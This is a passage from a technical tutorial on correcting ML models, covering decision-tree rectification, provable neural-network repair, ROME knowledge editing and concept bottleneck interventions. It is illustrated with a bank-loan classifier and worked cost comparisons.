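| contraceptive | 71.5% | 94.6% | 676 | 4,543 | 559 |
| compas | 86.3% | 99.6% | 1,022 | 465 | 341 |
| breast-tumor | 64.5% | 77.9% | 96 | 799 | 103 |
| balance (1 vs 2) | 81.8% | 80.9% | 15 | 111 | 15 |

Rectification's perfect agreement covers only the cases that triggered the corrections. The guarantee for unseen cases is weaker. Each rule holds for the oracle on every instance, so each correction reduces the number of possible instances on which the two models disagree. The experiment does not measure how much this helps with new customers.

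Retraining had no such guarantee, and it could undo earlier corrections. When the researchers limited tree depth to improve initial accuracy, retraining left agreement lower than before on six of the 13 problems. On biodegradation, agreement fell from 86.8% to 76.3%. The limit probably contributed, since a shallow tree can represent few exceptions. Rectification did not apply the limit and produced a tree with 57,826 nodes.

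However, retraining often did better at first. With no depth limit, one round of retraining increased agreement more than one rectification on nine of the 13 problems. On compas, one round raised it from 86.3% to 99.6%, whereas one rectification raised it to 87.9%. A developer who wants broad improvement from a few corrections might therefore prefer retraining, but guaranteeing particular predictions requires rectification. Rectification was also much faster. On the bank data, it made all the corrections in 13 seconds, whereas retraining took more than two hours.

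The experiment measured agreement with the oracle, which can be wrong. On breast-tumor, the oracle was right only 53.5% of the time, so a tree that copied it perfectly would still be a poor classifier.

### Customers whom the rules do not cover

The corrected loan classifier still refuses customer 010, who has a high income, a repaid loan and no debts. It refuses all four customers with high incomes. Alice would probably object, but her rules don't require a loan for any of them, and rectification doesn't extend her rules to customers they don't cover.

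How many errors one rule fixes depends on the data. In the distillation study, some rules fixed several disagreements at once. On the bank data, however, 153 disagreements took 153 corrections, so the typical rule fixed little beyond the case that prompted it. An expert would have to supply those rules one by one.

Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, in *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (2023), study corrections that can generalise. In their version of the story, the model lends only to homeowners with a high income and no debts. Alice is sure that it should also lend to two other kinds of customer:

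- Bob has a low income and no home of his own, but he has no debts and has repaid a loan;
- Cindy and Dan have low incomes and debts, but they own their homes and have repaid loans.

Their postulates for adding positive examples require the edited model to accept all the examples. If the original model already accepted them, it must stay the same. The result must not depend on how the examples are worded, and adding further examples that the edited model already accepts must not change it. Unlike rectification, an edit may change predictions for customers outside the examples.

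Many different edits satisfy these postulates. With four yes-or-no features there are 16 possible customers, and the old model lends to two of them.

| Edit | Who gets a loan afterwards | Customers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic | Only the new examples | 2 |
| Basic | The old borrowers and the new examples | 4 |
| Min-generalisation | People who have repaid a loan and either own a home or have no debts | 6 |
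| Dilation | People with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 |
| Trivial | Everyone | 16 |

The basic edit gives the same result as rectification. Dilation counts the features that separate each customer from the nearest old borrower, then accepts everyone within the smallest distance that includes all the new examples. Bob, Cindy and Dan are each two features away, so dilation makes the model approve loans for almost everybody.

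Min-generalisation pairs each new example with the nearest old borrower and accepts everyone with the features the two share. Bob and his nearest match have both repaid a loan and have no debts, so the model accepts everyone who meets those two conditions. This sensible-sounding policy makes the model refuse a homeowner with a high income and no debts who has never repaid a loan, although the old model accepted that customer and nobody objected.

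Adding negative examples can create further problems. Suppose Alice is also certain that the bank should refuse Emir, a homeowner with a low income, debts and no repaid loan. If the developer first uses dilation to include Bob, Cindy and Dan, then the reverse operation to exclude Emir, the model refuses all four. Schwind and colleagues avoid this by removing only the negative examples themselves after the dilation.

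Generalising therefore addresses the objection that rules cover too little, but someone still has to choose how to generalise, and the postulates offer little guidance. If the bank wants the model to learn a pattern from Alice's examples, it can edit or retrain the model and test the result on past cases. If the bank wants to know exactly whose predictions will change, rectification is the safer method. Alice can then look at customers such as 010 and write another rule.

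### How reliable the expert has to be

Rectification always gives the rules priority over the model. Coste-Marquis and Marquis justify this by noting that the model's training data may contain errors. They consider this priority reasonable in many situations, but leave the handling of faulty rules to future research. Schwind and colleagues likewise assume that the new examples contain no errors.

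Rectification changes a prediction only where the rules and the model disagree. If both kinds of error cost the bank the same, rectification is worthwhile only if the rules are right in more than half of those cases. Under the costs used with Chow's rule, being right in 20% of them was enough to justify rejecting a prediction. A rule can therefore be reliable enough to send cases to Alice but not to correct the model.

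Alice's first rule is harder to justify when a default costs more than refusing someone who would have repaid. If it again costs five times as much, lending to customers like Bob is cheaper than refusing them only if more than 83% of them repay.

In the story by Schwind and colleagues, Alice remembers two customers with profiles similar to Bob's who had loans without trouble. That is weak evidence, because even if only 70% of such customers repaid, two chosen at random would both repay almost half the time. If 17 randomly chosen customers with his profile had all repaid, the bank could be 95% confident that more than 83% of such customers repay. Such records may be scarce, since a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

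A correct explanation of a wrong prediction can also make a bad rule. In an example from PyXAI's documentation, a decision tree wrongly predicts that a defendant will not reoffend. The sufficient reason for the prediction is that the defendant has no prior offences, is not under 25 and has a score factor of 0. The example assumes the user knows that everyone who fits this description should get the opposite prediction, and rectifies the tree accordingly. One mistake does not justify such a broad rule. The tree's predictions that someone would not reoffend were right 65% of the time on the test data, so reversing a typical group of them would create more errors than it fixed.

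Before correcting the model, the developer can measure how much it disagrees with the rules. Coste-Marquis and Marquis define the knowledge compliance degree as the share of possible instances for which the model's answer satisfies the rules. For the loan classifier it is 3/8, because only the answers for 010, 011 and 111 satisfy them. They suggest that a low value may be a reason to clean the training data or relearn the model instead of correcting it.

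The developer can also compute this share for part of the population. It is 3/4 among customers who have repaid a loan and 0 among those who have not. A low value for one group may mean that the training data contain wrong values for the feature that defines that group. The developer should therefore check whether the bank recorded repaid loans incorrectly, perhaps by swapping "yes" and "no". If so, fixing the records and retraining the classifier might also correct the predictions for customers with high incomes, which Alice's rules leave unchanged.

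### When the rules should not always win

*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* distinguishes three situations by how much priority a user's rule should have over existing knowledge. When a developer is debugging a model, the new rule overrides existing knowledge. When several experts evaluate a model before release, neither the new rule nor existing knowledge automatically takes priority, so the system may weaken or reject a rule to preserve known cases. After release to many users, existing knowledge takes priority, and feedback mainly fills gaps in it.

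The framework also drops the assumption that the whole classifier is available as a formula. It starts with a set of cases whose predictions are known and a set of explanatory rules, which may be inaccurate. A rule's accuracy is the share of the known cases it covers for which the model gives the rule's answer. For example, "low income means refusal" covers four of the eight customers in the original loan classifier, and the model refuses two of them, so the rule's accuracy is 1/2.

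This suits a bank that buys a model and cannot inspect it. However, changing the rules does not necessarily change the model. The framework allows the rules to diverge from the classifier as feedback accumulates, so Alice could end up with rules she agrees with while the model still refuses Bob. The framework offers definitions and an analysis of postulates rather than a tested correction tool.

Rules can also come from data. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) search a dataset for rules such as "everyone with an income above $50,000 and a permanent job gets a loan". They keep only rules with 100% confidence, meaning the data contain no exceptions, and ensure that the rules do not conflict. They then use rectification to make a decision tree or random forest follow these rules.

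Rectifying random forests in this way improved their predictive performance on 12 of 13 datasets. The gains were generally small but could exceed 10%. This is some evidence that mined rules can be more reliable than the model they correct, even though both come from data.

A rule without exceptions may still rest on very few cases, because the method requires only one supporting case. If 20% of a group default, five customers from that group will all repay about a third of the time. A search through many combinations of features will find some small groups with no defaults by chance.

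Mined rules can also reinforce a spurious feature. For example, the rule "snow means wolf" has 100% confidence in the wolf classifier's training photographs, so rectifying the classifier with it would force the classifier to keep its mistake. A person who knows about wolves would reject the rule but would have trouble writing a better one, because the classifier's inputs are pixels and none of them stands for "snow" or "wolf".

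## Repairing a neural network without retraining it

Rectification works on a decision tree because each path covers its own group of customers, so the developer can change the answer on one path without changing the others. In a neural network, each weight helps compute the output for many inputs, so a change that fixes one prediction may alter thousands of others.

Given a network with weights θ, a set of inputs X and a condition on the output for each of them, the repair problem is to find a change δ that

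minimises ‖δ‖ such that the network with weights θ + δ meets the condition for every x in X.

‖δ‖ is the size of the change. It can be the sum of the absolute changes to the weights (the L1 norm) or the largest single absolute change (the L∞ norm). X can be a list of misclassified cases or a region that contains infinitely many inputs. Researchers look for a small change, hoping the network will behave as before on all other inputs.

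### Repairing the last layer by hand

The two-neuron network from the section on verification scores customers by income a and debts b. Its neurons are h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the bank lends if the score s = h1 − h2 is above 0. Suppose Alice is certain the bank should lend to a customer with an income of 0.8 and debts of 0.6. For this customer, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.4, so the score is −0.2. The developer wants to raise the score to at least 0.1 by adding d1 and d2 to the output weights, 1 and −1.

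1. The new score is 0.2(1 + d1) + 0.4(−1 + d2), so the requirement is 0.2·d1 + 0.4·d2 ≥ 0.3.
2. The smallest change in the L1 norm is d2 = 0.75 and d1 = 0.
3. This change affects everyone with a + b above 1. A customer with an income of 0.9 and debts of 0.7 goes from −0.4 to 0.05 and gets a loan that nobody meant to grant.
4. The developer therefore adds a second requirement, that this customer's score stays at or below 0. This means 0.2·d1 + 0.6·d2 ≤ 0.4.
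5. The smallest change that meets both requirements is d1 = d2 = 0.5. The two customers now score 0.1 and 0.

The second requirement applies only to the customer it specifies. The score of someone with an income of 1 and debts of 0.7 still rises from −0.4 to 0.1, so they get a loan.

Both requirements are linear in d1 and d2, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of weights. Changes to an earlier layer are harder because they pass through ReLUs, which can switch on or off as the weights change.

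### Asking a verifier for new weights

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, handle any single layer by turning a verification query around. A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input. They keep the faulty inputs fixed and search for weights:

1. Compute the signals that reach the chosen layer for each faulty input. These signals are now constants.
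2. Build a new network whose inputs are the changes to that layer's weights.
3. Ask a verifier whether any changes no larger than δ give the required outputs.
4. Repeat with larger or smaller δ to find the smallest that works.

This finds the smallest change to the weights of that layer, but the network's behaviour can still change a lot. Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on a network for handwritten digits whose developers had trained it to mislabel 100 secret images, as a watermark that proves ownership. The smallest L∞ change to the last layer that altered the network's answer for one of these images reduced its accuracy from 97% to 87% on average. Altering the answers for all 100 reduced it to 5%.

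They also tried to make one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks satisfy a safety property over a whole region. Their loop repaired the network on the known counterexamples, ran the verifier to find another, added it to the list and repeated. They stopped it after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. A later version of this approach, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), finished on networks of this family. Four of these networks, repaired for one property, agreed with the originals on at least 99.1% of a large grid of inputs.

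Spreading a repair over several layers can make it smaller. In a toy example from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021), the best change to one layer has size 2.21, while a change to two layers has size 2.11. Repairing a network over a whole region of inputs is hard in theory, even when only a few weights may change, because the solver must find weights that work for every input in the region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* conjectures that this is as hard as any problem of that "there exist, for all" form. The paper also notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, so the developer should verify the rounded network.

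### Separating activation from value

Suppose the developer wants to repair the loan network's first layer by changing the weight of debts in the second neuron from 1 to w. The neuron's sum becomes a + w·b − 1. This changes both the neuron's value and which customers switch it on. Because of the second effect, the score follows different formulas for different values of w.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, remove it by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the old weights and decides only which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, using those on-off decisions, and the developer changes only its weights. Alice's customer switches the second neuron on, so their score is

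0.2 − (0.8 + 0.6w − 1) = 0.4 − 0.6w.

This is linear in w, and w = 0.5 gives the required 0.1. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the output is linear in the weights of any one layer of the value copy. A linear program can therefore find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists.

The method can also repair some whole regions of inputs. A linear region is a set of inputs that switch on the same neurons, and within it the output is a linear function of the input. If the outputs at the region's corners meet a linear condition, so do the outputs at every point between them. The activation copy never changes, so repair doesn't move the regions, and the developer only has to repair their corners. But on networks of practical size, the tool could find these corners only for lines and flat slices through the input space.

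The repaired network's score can also jump at the border between regions, which never happens in an ordinary ReLU network. With w = 0.5, a customer with an income of 0.6 and debts just under 0.4 scores about 0.2. Slightly higher debts switch the second neuron on with a value of about −0.2, and the score jumps to 0.4.

### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network. Their method, REASSURE, works like this:

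1. Find the linear region A that contains the faulty input, from the neurons that the input switches on.
2. Use a linear program to find the smallest linear function p(x) that makes the output correct everywhere in A when added to it.
3. Build a support function g(x) that is 1 inside A and falls quickly to 0 outside.
4. Add the patch ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K) to the output, where K is at least as large as p can get.

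Inside region A, g is 1 and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0, so the patch adds nothing. Fu and Li prove that if g is steep enough, regions that do not touch A keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it.

Such a repair can cover too many cases or too few, depending on the region. In the loan network, Alice's customer shares a region with everyone who has a + b above 1 and debts lower than their income. A patch that approved the whole region would also approve someone with an income of 1 and debts of 0.95. Large networks divide the input space into very many small regions, so a patch may cover few cases besides the one that prompted it. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE made a robot controller perform significantly worse inside the repaired regions.

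### Results on aircraft and image networks

The early provable methods fixed everything on their lists, and differed mainly in what else they broke.

| Network | Parameters | Method | Repaired | Effect elsewhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 752 images | accuracy 93.6% → 88.3% | 8.5 min |
| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100 lines from clear to foggy images | accuracy 96.5% → 94.1% | 11 min |
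| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,350 | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 10 flat slices | no errors on 5,466 points it had got right | 21 s |
| Simplified aircraft (HCAS) | about 3,000 | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 87 regions | accuracy 97.9% → 85.6% | 26 s |
| Simplified aircraft (HCAS) | about 3,000 | REASSURE | 87 regions | accuracy 97.9% → 97.8% | 2.5 s |

The SqueezeNet time is for repairing the layer that lost the least accuracy. Trying all ten layers in turn took over four hours. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty cases, also fixed all 752 images but lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points. On the aircraft network, the provable repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations outside the repaired slices, but it did not prove the safety property for the network's full five-dimensional input.

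The case for provable repair is weaker in the digit experiment. With one choice of settings, fine-tuning took under two seconds, reduced accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points and raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 for the provable repair in the table. With other settings, fine-tuning did much worse, and in one run accuracy fell to near chance and never recovered. The provable method has no such settings to choose, and its guarantee covers every degree of fog along the repaired lines.

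REASSURE's patches also have drawbacks. Each added about 66 parameters, so patching 87 regions added about 5,700 to a network of 3,000. For a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer. It corrected the classification of 50 images but reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, and the guarantee of locality applied to the network's internal signals instead of its inputs.

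### Provable repair of transformers

Provable repair has been slow to reach transformers, the kind of network behind language models. *RepTran* (2026) notes that PRoViT, a provable method for vision transformers, repairs only the final layer because these networks are so large. In a text classifier with two classes, that layer has only two weights for each incoming signal, which makes it hard to fix many cases without breaking others.

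Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repair the larger layer before it. Their program minimises the size of the weight change, subject to two sets of constraints:

- for each case in the repair set, the right class must beat its strongest rival by a chosen margin;
- for each case in a "remain" set, the present prediction must keep a margin of its own.

The activation function makes these margins non-linear in the weights, so WARP replaces the margins with straight-line approximations, solves the program, recomputes the approximations and solves again. The approximations could be wrong, so WARP checks the margins on the real network at the end. On two transformers, WARP fixed every case in the repair set and kept every prediction in the remain set. The repaired models resisted new attacks better than models repaired with methods based on ordinary training, by up to 18.8 percentage points.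 Fine-tuning the whole layer also fixed every case, but did worst on new attacks.

Two details weaken these guarantees. If the layer has too little influence on the prediction, WARP first fine-tunes it, and the researchers chose their test cases after that step. The perfect score on the remain set therefore doesn't cover predictions that the fine-tuning changed. WARP also certifies that the prediction will stay the same under small changes to the signals entering the repaired layer, but replacing one word in a sentence might move those signals much further.

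Other recent methods repair a particular property, such as fairness or robustness. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use bound propagation to make a network treat people consistently when they differ only in a protected feature. They report that the repair generalises to up to 95.93% of full datasets and 93.16% of the entire input space. This covers far more than a list of repaired cases, but a bank with a legal duty not to discriminate would still have to deal with the remaining 7%. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs robustness and shows the improvement by experiment. Under one strong attack, a digit classifier's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 73.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.7% to 97.0%.

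### Rewriting one fact in a language model

A bank's chatbot may still give Lille as the head office's location after the office has moved to Paris. Knowledge editing tries to correct that one fact by changing the model's weights. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a weight matrix W inside one layer as a memory. The matrix receives a key, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value, which represents the model's information about that subject.

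1. Run the model on text that mentions the bank and average the signals entering W at the end of the bank's name. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris".
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k* and changes its values for other keys as little as possible.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Let K contain the existing keys and V their values. ROME minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*, and the solution is

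Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C = KKᵀ shows how strongly existing keys use each direction. ROME estimates C from a sample of text.

Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one. W is (1, 0) and k* is (1, 1), so the stored value is 1, and the developer wants 3. If the first number is usually the larger one in existing keys, C might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* is (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9 and the update is (0.2, 1.8). The new matrix (1.2, 1.8) returns 3 for k*. The edit changes the output less for keys that are common in the sampled text, such as (1, 0), which now returns 1.2 instead of 1, than for rare ones, such as (0, 1), which now returns 1.8 instead of 0.

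Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject, then restored the model's internal signals one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer greatly affected how well an edit worked, but that there was almost no relation between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best. Tracing may still show where the model retrieves a fact. An edit can succeed elsewhere by overriding the old answer, so a successful edit is no evidence that the developer found where the model had stored the fact.

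### Testing an edited model

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three properties that researchers have traditionally tested, and two benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that add a fourth. For the chatbot they could be:

- reliability: it completes "The bank's head office is in" with "Paris";
- generalisation: it gives the same answer to "Where is the bank based?";
- locality: it still gives the right address for another bank;
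- consequences: it names the Seine when someone asks which river flows through the head office's city.

High scores can depend on how researchers collect the answers. Many tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer while scoring each next word. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of ordinary questions, QAEdit, and let models write their own answers. Average success was 38.5%, against well over 90% in earlier reports. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model use its own earlier words but stops it at the length of the correct answer. This is stricter than teacher forcing, but it misses errors that would come after that point, so an answer such as "Paris, though the head office is in Lille" would still pass.

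A single edit can also ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces earlier findings that this can happen with ROME when the subject of the edited fact is just one word fragment at the start of the prompt. In the case it examines, the denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the update were both outside their usual range by a factor of about a thousand. A developer could check the size of the update before applying it.

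Repeated edits are harder because small side effects add up and later edits can overwrite earlier ones (*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, 2026). *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested repeated edits to medical knowledge. The accuracy of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, fell to almost zero after 50 to 100 edits. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, also declined quickly. AlphaEdit, which tries to limit updates to directions that don't affect existing knowledge, kept moderate accuracy after 100 edits.

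The usual tests can miss this damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method. Three then scored no better than chance on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, although their edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked fine. A cautiously tuned LoRA left the exam score unchanged but still affected how the model weighed evidence. Anand gave the model passages that contradicted facts nobody had edited, and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the passage's. After the edits, the spread of these preferences across facts was 36% smaller, so the model distinguished less between passages it should believe and passages it should doubt. This is one researcher's preprint, but a bank whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents should run such a test.

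### Correcting a concept

Concept bottleneck models predict only from their scores for human-readable concepts, so a user can intervene more simply, by changing a score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses "detectors" for the parts that score the concepts and "front-end model" for the part that predicts from those scores. Suppose a bank's detectors read scanned application letters and its front-end model is the corrected loan classifier, which predicts "grant" for people with a low income and a repaid loan. If a detector misses Bob's repaid loan, the model rejects his application. Alice sets that concept to 1, and the prediction changes to "grant".

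This fixes one case without changing the weights, so the detector may misread the next letter in the same way. Some systems also let the user change the link between a concept and a prediction. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model classifies a picture as a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture has no such sign. Setting the entry for this concept to zero corrects the prediction.

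Simulated corrections usually help. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rises steadily as researchers replace more groups of predicted concepts with the true ones. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on often-misclassified classes from adding one concept to an image's description. But the researchers took that concept from the image's true class, which a user trying to work out the class would not know.

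Real users correct much less, although they intervene more often when the system is wrong. In the email study from the first section, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, the fitted statistical model implies that a typical participant intervened in about 12% of trials in which the system had detected the concepts wrongly, and in about 3% of those in which it had detected them correctly. Without the participants who never intervened, the figures are about 35% and 10%. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants also intervened less over time.

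A correction may have little effect if the network has learned to bypass its bottleneck. For example, the detector for "repaid loan" might output 0.83 for one kind of customer and 0.87 for another, and the front end could learn to use that difference. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that such leakage severely weakened corrections on one dataset, and that users can hardly correct models that learned their concepts without concept labels. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models with less apparent bypassing responded more strongly both to right corrections, which helped them, and to wrong ones, which harmed them.

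### How the guarantees compare

| Route | What the method guarantees | What the developer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | The required output on every listed case or region | Other inputs, except where a patch provably leaves them alone |
| Knowledge editing with ROME | One matrix returns the chosen value for the chosen key | Whether the model gives the new answer, and everything else it does |
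| Concept correction | The front end receives the corrected concept for this case | Whether the prediction becomes right, and whether the same error recurs |

Concepts also offer a way to write the rule that was so difficult to express in pixels for the wolf classifier. If a bottleneck has concepts for snow and for features of the animal, an expert can state that snow must not decide the class. When the front end is a decision tree, the developer can then rectify it to follow that rule. The guarantee would cover every combination of concepts, but if a detector labels a husky's white fur as snow, the tree would still apply a correct rule to the wrong concepts.

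## Choosing between the actions and automating the cycle

A bank that has found a flaw in its model can often take any of the four actions: accept the predictions, reject them, correct the model or relearn it. The cheapest choice depends on how many cases the flaw affects, how long the model will stay in service, and how many new errors a repair would cause.

### What each action costs

Suppose a flaw affects 200 of the 10,000 applications a bank decides each month. The model's predictions are wrong for half of those 200, and each wrong decision costs 100. Each review by Alice costs 20, writing and testing a rule costs 2,000, and retraining the model costs 15,000. Assume for now that Alice's reviews are always right and that either repair removes the flaw completely.

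| Action | Cost at the start | Cost per month | Total after 1 month | Total after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the predictions | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Reject them and ask Alice | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Correct the model with a rule | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Relearn the model | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

Accepting an affected prediction costs 50 on average and reviewing it costs 20, so rejecting is cheaper. This comparison applies Chow's rule to a group of cases. Compared with rejecting, the repair rule pays for itself in half a month and retraining in 3.75 months. A bank that plans to replace the model in three months should therefore not retrain it for this flaw.

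The ranking changes if the rule is too broad. Suppose it fixes the flaw but turns 50 correct predictions a month into wrong ones. These errors cost 5,000 a month, so over a year the rule costs 62,000, more than having Alice review every affected case. The rule stays the cheapest option over a year only if it causes at most ten new errors a month. Retraining can also cause new errors, and the bank should count them the same way.

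The ranking also changes if the fault recurs. A repair that costs F and lasts m months costs F/m per month, so retraining is cheaper than rejecting only if its effect lasts longer than 3.75 months. If fraudsters change their methods every month, writing a new rule each time costs 2,000 a month, while retraining each time costs 15,000. But if the fault comes from bad training data and keeps appearing in new forms, the bank might need eight rules in a year, which would cost 16,000, slightly more than retraining once.

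The bank can also combine the actions by rejecting predictions from the day it finds the flaw while it retrains the model. If retraining takes two months, the reviews over that period cost 8,000. Alice's decisions also give the developer new labelled examples.

### Changing the model or changing the data

In 2017, Shalini Ghosh and colleagues proposed an order in which to try repairs. Their method is for probabilistic models such as Markov chains, which describe a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The system learns a model from data and checks whether the model has a required property. If it doesn't, the system first tries model repair, a search for a small change to the probabilities that gives the model the property. If no such change exists, the system tries data repair, a search for a small change to the training data, such as dropping some examples, that gives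 the relearned model the property.

Suppose a bank's program decides each week whether to settle a waiting application or leave it for another week. It learned from 100 past decisions in which staff settled the application 70 times and left it 30 times, so it leaves an application waiting with probability 0.3. The bank wants at least 95% of applications settled within two weeks, but the program settles only 1 − 0.3² = 91%.

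- Model repair lowers the probability of waiting from 0.3 to 0.22, which raises the share to 95.2%.
- Data repair drops 10 of the 30 records in which staff left the application waiting. The program then learns a probability of 20/90, or 0.222, which is also low enough.

The two repaired programs behave almost identically, but the bank needs a different justification for each. Model repair makes sense if the records are accurate and the bank wants faster decisions than in the past, while data repair makes sense if the records are misleading, for example because the office was closed in those ten weeks. If the developer drops accurate records just to get the right result, retraining on the full data will bring the old behaviour back.

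### Systems that choose their own repair

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and changes its own parts while it runs. Maria Casimiro and colleagues listed repair tactics for such systems in 2021. The system could replace the model, ask people for more labels, reuse knowledge from a related task, remove the influence of bad training examples, or retrain.

Each tactic has a cost and an uncertain benefit. In the example above, suppose retraining has only a 60% chance of removing the flaw. The expected saving falls from 4,000 to 2,400 a month, so retraining pays for itself only if the model stays in service for more than 6.25 months.

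A more accurate model may also add little value to the system that uses it. If Alice reviews every application from the self-employed anyway, better predictions for them save the bank almost nothing. In 2022, Casimiro and colleagues separately estimated how much retraining would improve the predictions and how much that improvement would benefit the whole system. A probabilistic model checker, a verifier for systems that involve chance, uses both estimates to find the plan with the highest expected value. On a public dataset of real payment fraud, its plans came significantly closer to the best possible result than retraining on a schedule or in reaction to problems.

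### When to retrain

Models also go out of date as customers change. Suppose that the monthly cost of a model's errors rises steadily by k after each retraining, and that each retraining costs R. Retraining every T months then has an average monthly cost of

R/T + kT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2R/k). With R = 15,000 and k = 1,200, the bank should retrain every five months, at an average cost of 6,000 a month. Retraining every month would cost 15,600, and once a year 8,450.

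Real models rarely decline so steadily. A drift detector can replace the schedule by signalling when recent data differ from earlier data, but some differences don't make predictions worse. For example, the share of applicants with high incomes could double without affecting accuracy. In 2023, Ananth Mahadevan and Michael Mathioudakis introduced Cara, an algorithm that weighs the resources needed for retraining against the accuracy lost by answering new queries with a stale model. On real datasets, it was more accurate than drift detectors and retrained less often.

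Florence Regol and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers usually have to make this decision with very little evidence, because they have retrained the model only a few times. Their method forecasts how well the current model and possible new ones will perform over time, and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets. The user still has to state how much retraining costs compared with poor predictions, which Regol and colleagues acknowledge can be hard.

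All these policies assume that newer data will produce a better model. If the new photographs of wolves also have snow in the background, a classifier will learn to rely on snow no matter how often the developer retrains it.

### Verify, repair and verify again

A program can run part of the cycle without waiting for a complaint:

1. Ask a verifier whether the model has the required property.
2. If the verifier proves that it does, stop.
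3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, repair the model so that it handles that input correctly.
4. Add the counterexample to a list that every later repair must respect, and return to step 1.

This loop must end if there are eight possible customers and the rules never conflict, because each round permanently fixes at least one customer. With infinitely many possible inputs, though, it can run forever. Suppose a model lends to anyone with an income above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank wants it to refuse everyone below 0.5. The verifier returns a customer with an income of 0.4, and the smallest repair raises the model's limit to 0.4. If each new counterexample is halfway between the current limit and 0.5, the next ones are 0.45, 0.475 and so on, and the limit never reaches 0.5.

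*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that the loop ends for some simpler kinds of model and that it can fail to end in a general setting. Whether it always ends for neural networks remains an open question, but the paper's experiments suggest that common verifiers work well enough for repair in practice. A bank can also avoid the endless approach to 0.5 by requiring each repair to go a little further than is needed to fix the counterexample.

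The loop can also stop without an answer if the verifier runs out of time, or cycle endlessly if the requirements conflict. Suppose the program enforces Alice's rules in turn and keeps no list. Her two rules conflict on customer 100, so the program would switch between granting and refusing the loan forever. With the list, it would find that no model can satisfy both rules, and could pass the conflict to Alice.

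### A second round on the loan classifier

After the correction with Alice's rules, the loan classifier approves only people who have a low income and have repaid a loan, customers 110 and 111. The bank now checks whether a higher income could ever make someone lose the loan. The solver finds a counterexample in Bob (110), who gets a loan but would lose it if his income were high (010). Customer 111 would also lose the loan with a high income (011).

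More than one repair would remove the counterexamples. The program could refuse 110 and 111, after which the model would refuse everybody, or it could lend to 010 and 011. Both repairs change two predictions, so choosing the smallest change doesn't decide between them. Alice's first rule requires a loan for 110, and the property then requires one for 010 too. But the program could still fix the other pair by lending to 011 or by refusing 111.

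The same difficulty arises in automated planning, where a program needs a model of what each action does. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) cites a survey that sorts repair methods by the constraint the repaired model must satisfy. The survey also discusses which repaired model to aim for.

Suppose Alice settles the matter with a third rule, that a customer who has a high income and has repaid a loan should get a loan. Rectification changes the predictions for 010 and 011, and the classifier now grants a loan exactly when the customer has repaid one before.

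| Customer | Original model | After Alice's first two rules | After the third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | grant | refuse | refuse |
| 001 | grant | refuse | refuse |
| 010 | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 011 | refuse | refuse | grant |
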